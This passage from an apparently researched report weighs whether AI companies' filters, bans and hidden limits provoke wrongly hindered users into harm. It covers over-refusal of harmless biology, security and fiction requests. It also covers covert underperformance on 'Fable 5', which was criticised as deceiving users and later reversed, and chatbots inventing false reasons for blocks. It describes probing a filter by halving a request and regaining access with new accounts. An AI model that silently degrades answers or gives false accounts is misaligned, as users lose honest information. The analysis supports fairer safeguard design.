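Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 to find out what the campaigners wanted. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 per cent for access to GPT-4o, and only 1 per cent for compensation or a similar remedy. Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and had not finished checking its accuracy. The study had no category for threats, so it can't show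 how rare they were.

Lai found a possible sign of reactance. Of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms such as "forced", 16 (52 per cent) also protested in terms of users' rights, compared with about 15 per cent of the other posts. The group of 31 is very small, and people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to use words like "forced". In any case, demanding a right is very different from wanting to hurt someone.

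The best lead on hostile reactions is TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a summary of a podcast segment. It reports that users who wanted to keep the model were sending OpenAI employees threats, and that many of the complaints seemed to be AI-generated. The information came from Rune Kvist, who works for a different company, AIUC. Anyone with no earlier hostile intent who used a chatbot to write threats because of OpenAI's plans for GPT-4o would be a provoked user.

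This is weak evidence, because the summary doesn't quote any of the messages or give their number. One person with a chatbot could have written hundreds. Some senders may also have been reacting to an insult as much as to any loss of access. The summary dates from 10 November 2025, three months before the final retirement. Four days earlier, according to Wu, an OpenAI employee had written on X about GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon".

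### Other threats and attacks against AI companies

Police have investigated at least two other threats against Anthropic, but the motives are unknown. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* describes a man in South Korea who threatened the company's headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Anthropic passed his messages to the FBI, and the police who visited him found no dangerous materials. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) mentions a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Neither account links the threat to a ban or a refusal.

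People also threaten AI companies because they oppose AI. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that 52 per cent of Americans worry about AI, so many more people have doubts about the technology than have lost an account. Opponents of AI want these companies to offer less of it, whereas banned customers want more, so we can't learn anything about restrictions from a threat that mentions neither aim.

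One series of attacks did result from a lack of access, but not from resentment. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking and payment companies to extort money, and who then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker's stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt to reach it failed. The restriction made the model a target, which is a real drawback of keeping a powerful system from the public. But the attacker was already a criminal, so the restriction redirected an existing intent to do harm rather than creating one.

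### The break-even condition

Even if some provoked users exist, a restriction may still prevent more harm than it causes. It backfires only if

W × p × g > S × h

where

- W is the number of people it wrongly hinders
- p is the provocation rate, the share of those people who become provoked users
- g is the average harm that each provoked user does
- S is the number of malicious users it actually stops
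- h is the average harm that each of them would have done.

Dividing both sides by W × g gives the break-even provocation rate, (S × h) ÷ (W × g). If p is higher than that, the restriction causes more malicious harm than it prevents.

Suppose an AI service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. A screen catches 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, so it stops 900 malicious users and hinders 99,990 harmless ones. Suppose also that users who turn malicious because they were wrongly flagged do as much harm, on average, as those the screen stops. The screen would then do more harm than good if more than about 0.9 per cent of the people it wrongly flagged (900 of 99,990) turned malicious.

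All these inputs are illustrative because nobody has published reliable figures for any of them. The table shows how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Malicious users stopped | People wrongly hindered | Harm per provoked user, compared with h | Break-even rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic example | 900 | 99,990 | Equal | 0.9% |
| Provoked users do less harm | 900 | 99,990 | One fifth | 4.5% |
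| Half of those caught go elsewhere | 450 | 99,990 | Equal | 0.45% |
| Provoked users do more harm | 900 | 99,990 | Five times | 0.18% |
| The screen wrongly flags only 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | Equal | 9% |
| The company withdraws the service from everyone | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | Equal | 0.01% |

Cutting a screen's wrongful flags to a tenth makes the break-even provocation rate ten times higher, even if the screen catches no more malicious users. Withdrawing a service from everyone lowers that rate to one in 10,000, because it hinders about 10,000 harmless people for every malicious one. However, the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos left the rest of Anthropic's service running, so it should have provoked a smaller share of people than a ban that accused them of misconduct.

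### Is the real provocation rate likely to be that high?

A provocation rate of 0.9 per cent would be surprisingly high for ordinary AI users. Even among people with radical beliefs, fewer than 1 per cent ever commit radical violence. Sabotage and abusive messages may be more common, but they usually do less harm. The deliberately high estimate that one restricted person in 128 completes all seven steps to an act of harm gives a rate of 0.78 per cent, still just below the break-even rate in the basic example.

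The GPT-4o campaign offers another rough comparison. If 80 of the model's 800,000 remaining users had sent threats, the provocation rate would have been 0.01 per cent. The 80 is invented, and the true number could be much lower or higher. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, the screen in the basic example would provoke about ten users while stopping 900 malicious ones, and most of the ten would probably do less harm than a professional criminal.

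Ruling out a rate this low would take a very large study. If researchers followed about 330 wrongly restricted people and found no provoked users, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.9 per cent. They would need to follow about 30,000 people, and again find none, to be equally confident that it was below 0.01 per cent. They would also have to detect every provoked user, which would be difficult because people rarely admit to crimes in surveys.

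The harm provoked users do is as uncertain as their number. Most wrongly flagged people probably have no special skills. But filters also wrongly flag many security researchers and biologists, and an angry security researcher could do far more damage than a typical scammer. The table row where provoked users do five times the average harm may therefore be realistic for some cyber restrictions, though a skilled professional has a career to lose and better ways to complain.

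### How many malicious users does a restriction actually stop?

Malicious users can regain access after an AI company catches and bans them. Anthropic says it banned the operators of the platform used by the virologists in May 2026, but that they regained access within days. When it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was allegedly using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group of accounts. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban.

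Threat reports overrepresent persistent and well-funded groups, so most banned users may be easier to stop than the groups in those reports. Other people may never try to misuse a model because they expect it to refuse. Restrictions stop these people too, but a count of bans doesn't include them.

A restriction can also reduce harm without stopping anyone completely. Anthropic describes a researcher who was planning experiments to help bird flu adapt to mammals. Filters on its stronger models confined this work to its weakest ones, which offered mostly clerical help. Anthropic doesn't say that the researcher meant harm, but the same filters would limit someone who did. If a malicious user moves to a tool half as useful for doing harm, we can count that person as half stopped.

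S should therefore be the number of malicious users whose harm the restriction prevents, with fractions for those it only slows down. In the basic example, suppose 300 of the 900 people caught give up, 300 switch to a tool half as useful and 300 switch to one just as good. S would then be 300 + 150 + 0 = 450, and the break-even rate would be 0.45 per cent.

The condition also leaves out the harm a restriction does to legitimate work. A false refusal might delay a security team during an attack or stop a biologist from finishing a vaccine study. This harm can make a restriction a bad idea even if it provokes nobody into malicious use.

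### Hardened users and rare catastrophes

A restriction can also make malicious users more determined. Suppose half of the 900 people caught go elsewhere, and the ban leads each of them to do 20 per cent more harm. The extra harm equals that of 90 malicious users, which reduces the net benefit from 450 users' worth of harm to 360 and the break-even provocation rate from 0.45 to 0.36 per cent.

If those 450 people instead did twice as much harm, the extra harm would equal the harm the screen prevented, so the screen would have no net benefit even if it provoked nobody. Hardening on that scale seems unlikely, given that hateful language rose by only about 17 per cent after Twitter suspensions. Still, hardened users could easily matter more than provoked ones, because they already want to cause harm and often know how.

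Averages can mislead badly when one person could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 malicious users would each do one unit of harm, while the last would release a dangerous virus and do a million units. The average would be about 1,001 units, although nobody would do close to that amount.

If the screen is as likely to catch the most dangerous person as anyone else, it prevents 90 per cent of the expected harm, or about 901,000 units. But that person may also be the best at avoiding detection. If the screen has only a 10 per cent chance of stopping them, it prevents about 101,000 units on average. It still catches about 900 people, so a company that counted only its bans would hardly notice the difference.

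The break-even rate then depends on whether a provoked user could also cause a catastrophe:

- If provoked users do the same average harm as the malicious ones, 1,001 units, the break-even rate is about 0.1 per cent.
- If provoked users never do more than one unit each, the harm they cause cannot exceed 99,990 units even if everyone wrongly hindered is provoked. The screen prevents about 101,000, so no provocation rate could make it backfire.

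For restrictions on dangerous biology, the second case is probably closer to the truth. Very few people could make a biological weapon even with AI, and someone angry about a refusal is unlikely to want mass death. But the few who could make one are most likely trained biologists with laboratory access, who are also among the people biology filters most often wrongly refuse. Provoking a very small share of them could matter more than provoking a much larger share of ordinary users.

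Experience won't settle the question quickly, because years could pass without a catastrophe under either a good policy or a bad one. A company might conclude that its restriction was unnecessary when it had prevented a disaster, or that it was harmless when it had provoked someone who had not yet acted.

### What changes when open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models now take only months to match the abilities that companies withhold. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

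These delays affect the two sides of the break-even condition differently. The benefit of denying an ability shrinks once people can get it elsewhere, but a provoked user may stay angry for much longer. Suppose that malicious and provoked users do equal harm each month, and that provoked users remain active for two years. In the basic example, the break-even rate becomes:

- 0.9 per cent if no substitute appears for two years
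- 0.9 × 6/24 ≈ 0.23 per cent if a substitute appears after six months
- 0.9 × 3/24 ≈ 0.11 per cent if a substitute appears after three months.

The two-year figure is invented. People's anger may fade within weeks, as it seems to have done for some refused chatbot users, in which case denying access briefly could still be worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that provoked users can do harm immediately. If they need the ability the company is withholding, they too will have to wait for an open-weight model, and by then the block will no longer hold back the users who were already malicious.

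Delay can also have lasting benefits. If defenders use six months of restricted access to find and repair weaknesses in important software, attackers who later get an equally capable model will find fewer of them. Vaccines and other defences against biological attacks usually take longer to develop, so a delay of a few months would help less.

The published estimates of the gap also come from benchmarks, which may not measure the ability that a company wants to withhold. An open-weight model could match a closed one on a general test but be much worse at planning a laboratory experiment. Large models also need expensive hardware, although people can rent it or pay someone else to run the model.

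Each block on a closed model loses much of its value soon, when open-weight models catch up. But closed models keep improving too, so a company can always withhold its newest abilities for a few months. Keeping old blocks after open-weight models have caught up would stop few attackers and hinder more people who mean no harm. Lifting them would avoid provoking anyone new, but people who were already angry could still use the open-weight models.

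## Which design features make a restriction seem fair?

A company that keeps a restriction can still hinder fewer harmless people and anger them less. How many it hinders depends mainly on the filter's accuracy. Their anger may also depend on how the company makes its decisions and treats them, a subject that researchers have studied most closely in encounters with the police.

### Fair treatment by the police

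The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people follow rules largely because they consider an authority legitimate, meaning entitled to make the rules, and not only because they fear punishment. In Tyler's view, people see an authority as legitimate when it treats them fairly, even if they dislike its decision. Researchers call the perceived fairness of the process procedural justice and usually divide it into four elements.

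| Element | In a traffic stop | For a developer whose malware-detection rule an AI company blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chance to be heard | The officer listens to the driver before deciding | The developer can explain that the rule protects their own servers |
| Neutral decisions | The officer applies the same rule to every driver | Other users who make the same request get the same response |
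| Respect | The officer is polite | The notice does not accuse the developer of writing malware |
| Trustworthy motives | The officer explains that the stop is meant to prevent accidents | The company gives its real reason, which is more than its own commercial interest |

A meta-analysis of 64 studies found that people who thought the police and other authorities acted fairly were more likely to consider them legitimate, and those who considered them legitimate were more likely to obey the law. Both links held in studies that followed the same people over time, but a direct link between fair treatment and obedience did not. So if fairness makes people more law-abiding, it probably does so by making the authority seem legitimate.

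*Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) finds little evidence that fairer treatment causes people to obey. It argues that people form their opinions of the police over a lifetime, from their families, communities and history, so a few polite encounters should not change them much. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already respect the police or obey the law may judge police behaviour to be fairer (Trinkner, 2019). *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith, 2020) considers another possibility, that a stable characteristic, such as a trusting nature, leads people both to respect the police and to judge them fair.

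Randomized trials can rule out these alternatives, but their results are mixed. In the Queensland Community Engagement Trial in Australia, police ran 60 roadside breath-testing operations and used a script based on the four elements in half of them, chosen at random. Drivers who heard the script rated the police as fairer, though only about 13 per cent of drivers returned the survey. A similar trial in Scotland left drivers less satisfied with the police. The researchers suspected that officers had resented how their managers imposed the new approach.

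David Weisburd and colleagues published a trial in 2022 that measured crime as well as opinions. It covered 120 high-crime areas in three American cities, half of which got officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice. These officers treated people more respectfully and made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, and crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the other areas. This partly answers Nagin and Telep's 2020 paper. But residents did not come to see the police as more legitimate, so the training may have worked in a different way from the one Tyler proposed.

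Nagin and Telep are most doubtful that fair treatment prevents theft and violence, because nearly everyone already accepts that these are wrong. If they are right, a polite and well-explained refusal would do little to stop a provoked user from attacking someone. It might do more to stop users from evading restrictions, because a rule against opening a second account has little moral force of its own and depends more on respect for whoever made it.

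Nagin and Telep also think fair treatment is valuable for its own sake. *The limits of procedural justice* adds that tactics for gaining people's compliance need moral scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. For example, an AI company could use a courteous notice to make an unjustified restriction easier to accept, but the people hindered by the restriction would be no better off.

### Advance notice and reasons

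Like AI companies, moderators of online discussions have to enforce rules on large numbers of strangers. In an experiment published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias randomly varied whether 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science forum opened with an announcement of the rules. The announcement raised newcomers' compliance by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by 70 per cent on average, so telling people about limits in advance doesn't necessarily drive them away.

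Explaining a decision afterwards also seems to help, but the evidence is weaker. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from automated tools worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for a company that blocks millions of requests. However, the explanations weren't randomly assigned, so moderators may have explained removals mainly to people who seemed willing to learn.

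Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed and found that 37 per cent did not understand why, and only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair.

Warnings can also influence people who are already hostile. Mustafa Mikdat Yildirim and colleagues (2021) identified about 4,300 Twitter users who had posted hateful language and followed someone Twitter had recently suspended. They publicly warned a random selection of these users that they too could lose their accounts. A single warning reduced the share of hateful tweets by about 10 per cent over the following week, and more respectful versions seemed to work better. The effect faded within a month. The study suggests that a warning before a ban could influence some hostile users, but a fraudster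 who expects to lose accounts would probably ignore it.

### Appeals and decision-makers

Tyler thought it important that people have a chance to be heard, and an appeal gives them one. But when Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested several ways of appealing against automated moderation, none made people see the decisions as fairer or more trustworthy than they did with no appeal. People used their appeals to dispute the decision, but also to object to the rules, the use of automation and inconsistent enforcement. An appeal form could not settle any of those broader objections.

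Who makes the decision seems to matter more. Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) showed moderation decisions to 100 American Facebook users and randomly varied who had supposedly made each one: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms. The researchers had expected juries to rate highest, because jurors are independent of the company and represent its users.

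Whether participants agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they considered it more than who had made it. They were judging decisions about other people's posts, and people who have lost their own accounts may care even more about the result. A company that wrongly blocks a biologist's harmless work is therefore unlikely to persuade them that the block is fair by having a respected panel confirm it.

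### What users of AI tools get

Few of the AI services examined in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offered much procedural justice. The University of Chicago researchers collected the policies of 14 American text and image tools in late 2024. Only five clearly described a way to appeal other than legal action, and most of those appeals covered restricted accounts rather than blocked requests. One image generator told users to try a different prompt if they were unhappy with the result.

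Gao and colleagues also collected 1,123 Reddit posts about moderation in six of the tools and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. Users of three tools praised the filters for blocking harmful material such as fake pornography. The complaints closely match Tyler's elements.

| Complaint | Tools affected, out of six | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring the purpose of a task | 6 | Filters flagged violence in fiction |
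| Inconsistent decisions | 5 | One couple of comic-book heroes could get married in a picture, but another could not |
| Unclear explanations | 5 | ChatGPT did not know why a filter had blocked a drawing of a fox |
| Blocking harmless requests | 5 | A filter rejected the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait |
| Unclear rules | 3 | A user could not tell which words counted towards a hidden limit |
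| Poor appeals | 3 | A banned user waited five months to get an account back |

Reddit posts about filters help show why some explanations fail. They can't show how common the problems are, because people who write about filters there are more likely to have had trouble with them. Users often asked the chatbot why it had blocked them, but a separate filter may have made the decision, and the chatbot then invented a plausible reason. A false reason could be worse than none, because the user may spend time fixing something that was never the problem.

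Some users had become so wary of warnings that they stopped trying harmless ideas. One eventually stopped using the image generator. This also suggests that poor treatment makes people leave, but none of the complaints Gao and colleagues describe involves a threat.

The policies have changed since then. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says that users can appeal by email and that OpenAI will reverse a restriction if the appeal succeeds. However, it says only that OpenAI "may" give reasons for a restriction. It also warns that misusing the complaints process could lead to further action. This may discourage time-wasters, but a user who has lost an account by mistake could reasonably worry that complaining would make things worse.

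### Wording that leaves people a choice

A company can sometimes make a rule less irritating by rephrasing it. In five experiments with students and members of the public, psychologists compared messages about what people should not do with messages about what they should do. The prohibitions caused more reactance in all five. Participants also saw them as less legitimate, which appeared to explain part of the difference. An AI company could write "Submit only code you have permission to test" instead of "Do not submit other people's code".

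Another technique is to end a forceful message with a reminder that the reader is free to decide. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) cites research in which such postscripts reduced reactance mainly when the rest of the message was forceful. It also reports an experiment in which 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 read messages urging them to get a vaccine. A joke slightly reduced reactance among people who found it funny, but overall it made people more annoyed. Companies might therefore do better to leave jokes out of their refusals.

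Unlike advice, a refusal removes an option, so telling a blocked user that "the choice is yours" would be false and probably infuriating. The company can honestly offer some choice by listing what the user can still do, such as appealing, applying for vetted access or continuing with a less capable model.

Anthropic uses the last of these options for its Fable models. According to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research, when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Claude normally sends it to the weaker Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered, and can return to Fable at any time. A biologist with a routine question may still get a useful answer, and someone seeking dangerous help gets only what the weaker model will provide.

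### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it did not plan to notify users about every restriction. It said it would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. It admitted that these filters were broader than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but estimated that they would affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

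Another restriction appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. If a request seemed to be about developing the most advanced language models, Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic's methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and slightly adjusting its parameters. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

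In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic gave safety as its motive, citing concern about helping other developers build powerful AI without comparable safeguards. The card also notes that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks the company's terms, so critics could see the limit as protecting Anthropic's business, and some did. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

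Others objected mainly to the concealment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes Elie Bakouch, an AI training specialist, who called it "lying to the user". The limit would have affected few requests, but anyone who got a poor answer about building AI could wonder whether Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose. Zheng and colleagues' experiment found that vague answers annoyed people less than refusals, but its participants did not know the chatbot was holding anything back.

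Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses. A hidden one can be narrower, which had let Anthropic release the model quickly and with very few false alarms. According to the system card's list of changes for 11 June, flagged requests would now go to an Opus model, as in other restricted areas. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal that gives the general reason.

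The reversal made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this type of refusal entirely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that harmless users might experience more false positives as a result of the change while the company refined its filters. A visible limit may therefore hinder more people than a hidden one, but it lets them know what has happened and seek help elsewhere.

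The dispute is only one case, and it combined concealment, a suspected commercial motive and an unusually vocal group of users, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the hidden limit provoked the most prominent outcry, even though the cybersecurity and biology filters affected far more people. The known critics criticised Anthropic publicly rather than attacking it.

Anthropic has since narrowed its visible filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 per cent fewer interventions, and that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions.

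In the basic example, wrongly hindering 85 per cent fewer people would raise the break-even provocation rate from 0.9 to 6 per cent, if the screen still stopped as many malicious users. Anthropic's change may not raise the rate that much, because some of the requests it no longer blocks could be dangerous.

### What each feature costs in security

The table rates the evidence that each feature reduces either the number of people wrongly hindered or their resentment. The ratings and security drawbacks are judgements, since no known experiment has compared these features in a working AI service.

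| Feature | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence | Security cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow scope | People's agreement with a decision affected its legitimacy more than who made it | Strong for hindering fewer people, indirect for reducing anger | Moderate: a narrower filter may miss dangerous requests |
| Advance notice | Newcomers followed Reddit's rules more often after an announcement | Good, but from one discussion forum | Low if the notice describes what is forbidden and not how the company detects it |
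| Reasons | Reddit users who got explanations had fewer later posts removed | Moderate, because the main study was not an experiment | Low for a general category, high for the exact trigger |
| Appeal | Companies have restored wrongly banned accounts, but appeal forms did not make moderation seem fairer | Strong for correcting mistakes, weak for reducing anger | Moderate: reviewers may restore malicious users |
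| Consistency | Users of five of the six AI tools complained about inconsistent decisions | Weak, because nobody has tested it separately | Low to moderate: attackers can learn to predict a consistent filter |
| Graded access | Vetted specialists can continue legitimate work | Weak, because nobody has measured how rejected applicants react | Moderate: attackers may buy an identity or misuse a real one |
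| Openness about limits | Hidden limits on Fable 5 caused an outcry | Weak, because it was a single case | Moderate to high: attackers know when to try again |

Narrow scope deserves priority because it keeps people from being wronged. Advance notice is the easiest feature to provide, and a company can give it without describing its filters. The case for openness is stronger than its rating suggests, because users have a reason to want honesty even if concealment would make them less angry.

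The features can also conflict. Graded access lets a security researcher keep working, but it means two people who send the same request get different answers. A company can reduce this conflict by publishing the conditions for access and applying them to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that teams whose legitimate work is affected can apply for adjusted safeguards, which at least tells them an exemption exists. Consistency may also help by making a rule feel settled, if the small experiments on certain and uncertain restrictions are right.

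### Explaining a block without helping an attacker

Giving reasons for a block and allowing appeals help honest users correct a mistake, but they also help malicious users learn how to avoid a block. How much they help depends on how much detail they give. Suppose one line in a 1,000-line request triggers a filter. If the notice identifies the line, an attacker can change it immediately. Without that information, the attacker can submit half of the lines, see whether the filter blocks them, and keep dividing the half that contains the problem. Finding the line this way takes about ten attempts, because each attempt halves the number of lines left to check.

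Withholding the exact reason for a block delays a persistent attacker only briefly if the filter reacts to a single line and allows unlimited attempts. It protects more when the filter checks the whole conversation or the account's history, since removing one line may not lift the block. Hiding the block itself would make probing even harder, but the company would have to deceive honest users too.

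Limiting the number of attempts protects better than not telling users why a message was blocked, but honest users retry too. One user in Gao and colleagues' study complained of having to redo a message ten times to find the offending words. If a company treats every retry as a sign of bad intent, it may ban people its filter has already inconvenienced. It could instead slow down further attempts on the same subject and offer a review, without counting the blocked requests towards a ban. A stricter limit is easier to justify for extremely dangerous subjects, such as making a virus more infectious.

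A workable compromise when explaining a refusal is to name the category of the rule but not what triggered it. From "Our filter classified this as malware development", a developer knows what to dispute but learns little about how the filter works. El Touny similarly suggests that when Copilot refused to summarise reports about Gaza, a sentence about graphic violence and an ongoing conflict would have been clearer than "blocked content". The category has to come from the filter that made the decision, because otherwise a chatbot may guess.

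Appeals require a different compromise, because reviewers will sometimes restore a malicious user's access. In the basic example, suppose every blocked user appeals and reviewers judge 95 per cent of both harmless and malicious users correctly. They would restore access to about 94,990 of the 99,990 harmless users and 45 of the 900 malicious ones. The screen would then block 855 malicious users and about 5,000 harmless ones, which raises the break-even provocation rate from 0.9 to about 17 per cent.

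That improvement depends on people using the appeal. If only a tenth of the harmless users appealed but all the malicious ones did, the rate would barely rise, to 0.94 per cent. Users appealed about 3.5 per cent of the bans that Anthropic imposed in the first half of 2026, although many of the banned accounts may have been fake. An appeal button in the notice would probably lead more harmless users to appeal than an email address on a policy page would. The calculation also assumes that a successful appeal removes the grievance, which is less likely if the user has waited five months.

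Reviewers can limit the damage by giving people who appeal a decision and a general reason, without describing the evidence. They can also restore ordinary access first and require stronger proof before restoring access to dangerous capabilities. People could then get help with spreadsheets without proving that they are biologists, and a malicious user who won an appeal would not automatically regain full access.

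Some details must stay secret, such as the signals that identify a network of fake accounts. An independent panel of experts could examine them confidentially, check a sample of blocked requests and publish how often the company was wrong. This would give users better reason to trust the filter than the company's own assurance, without teaching them how to evade it. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that many people would accept such a panel's authority. The panel would need the power to make the company correct its mistakes, because people who remain wrongly blocked have little reason to care who reviewed the filter.
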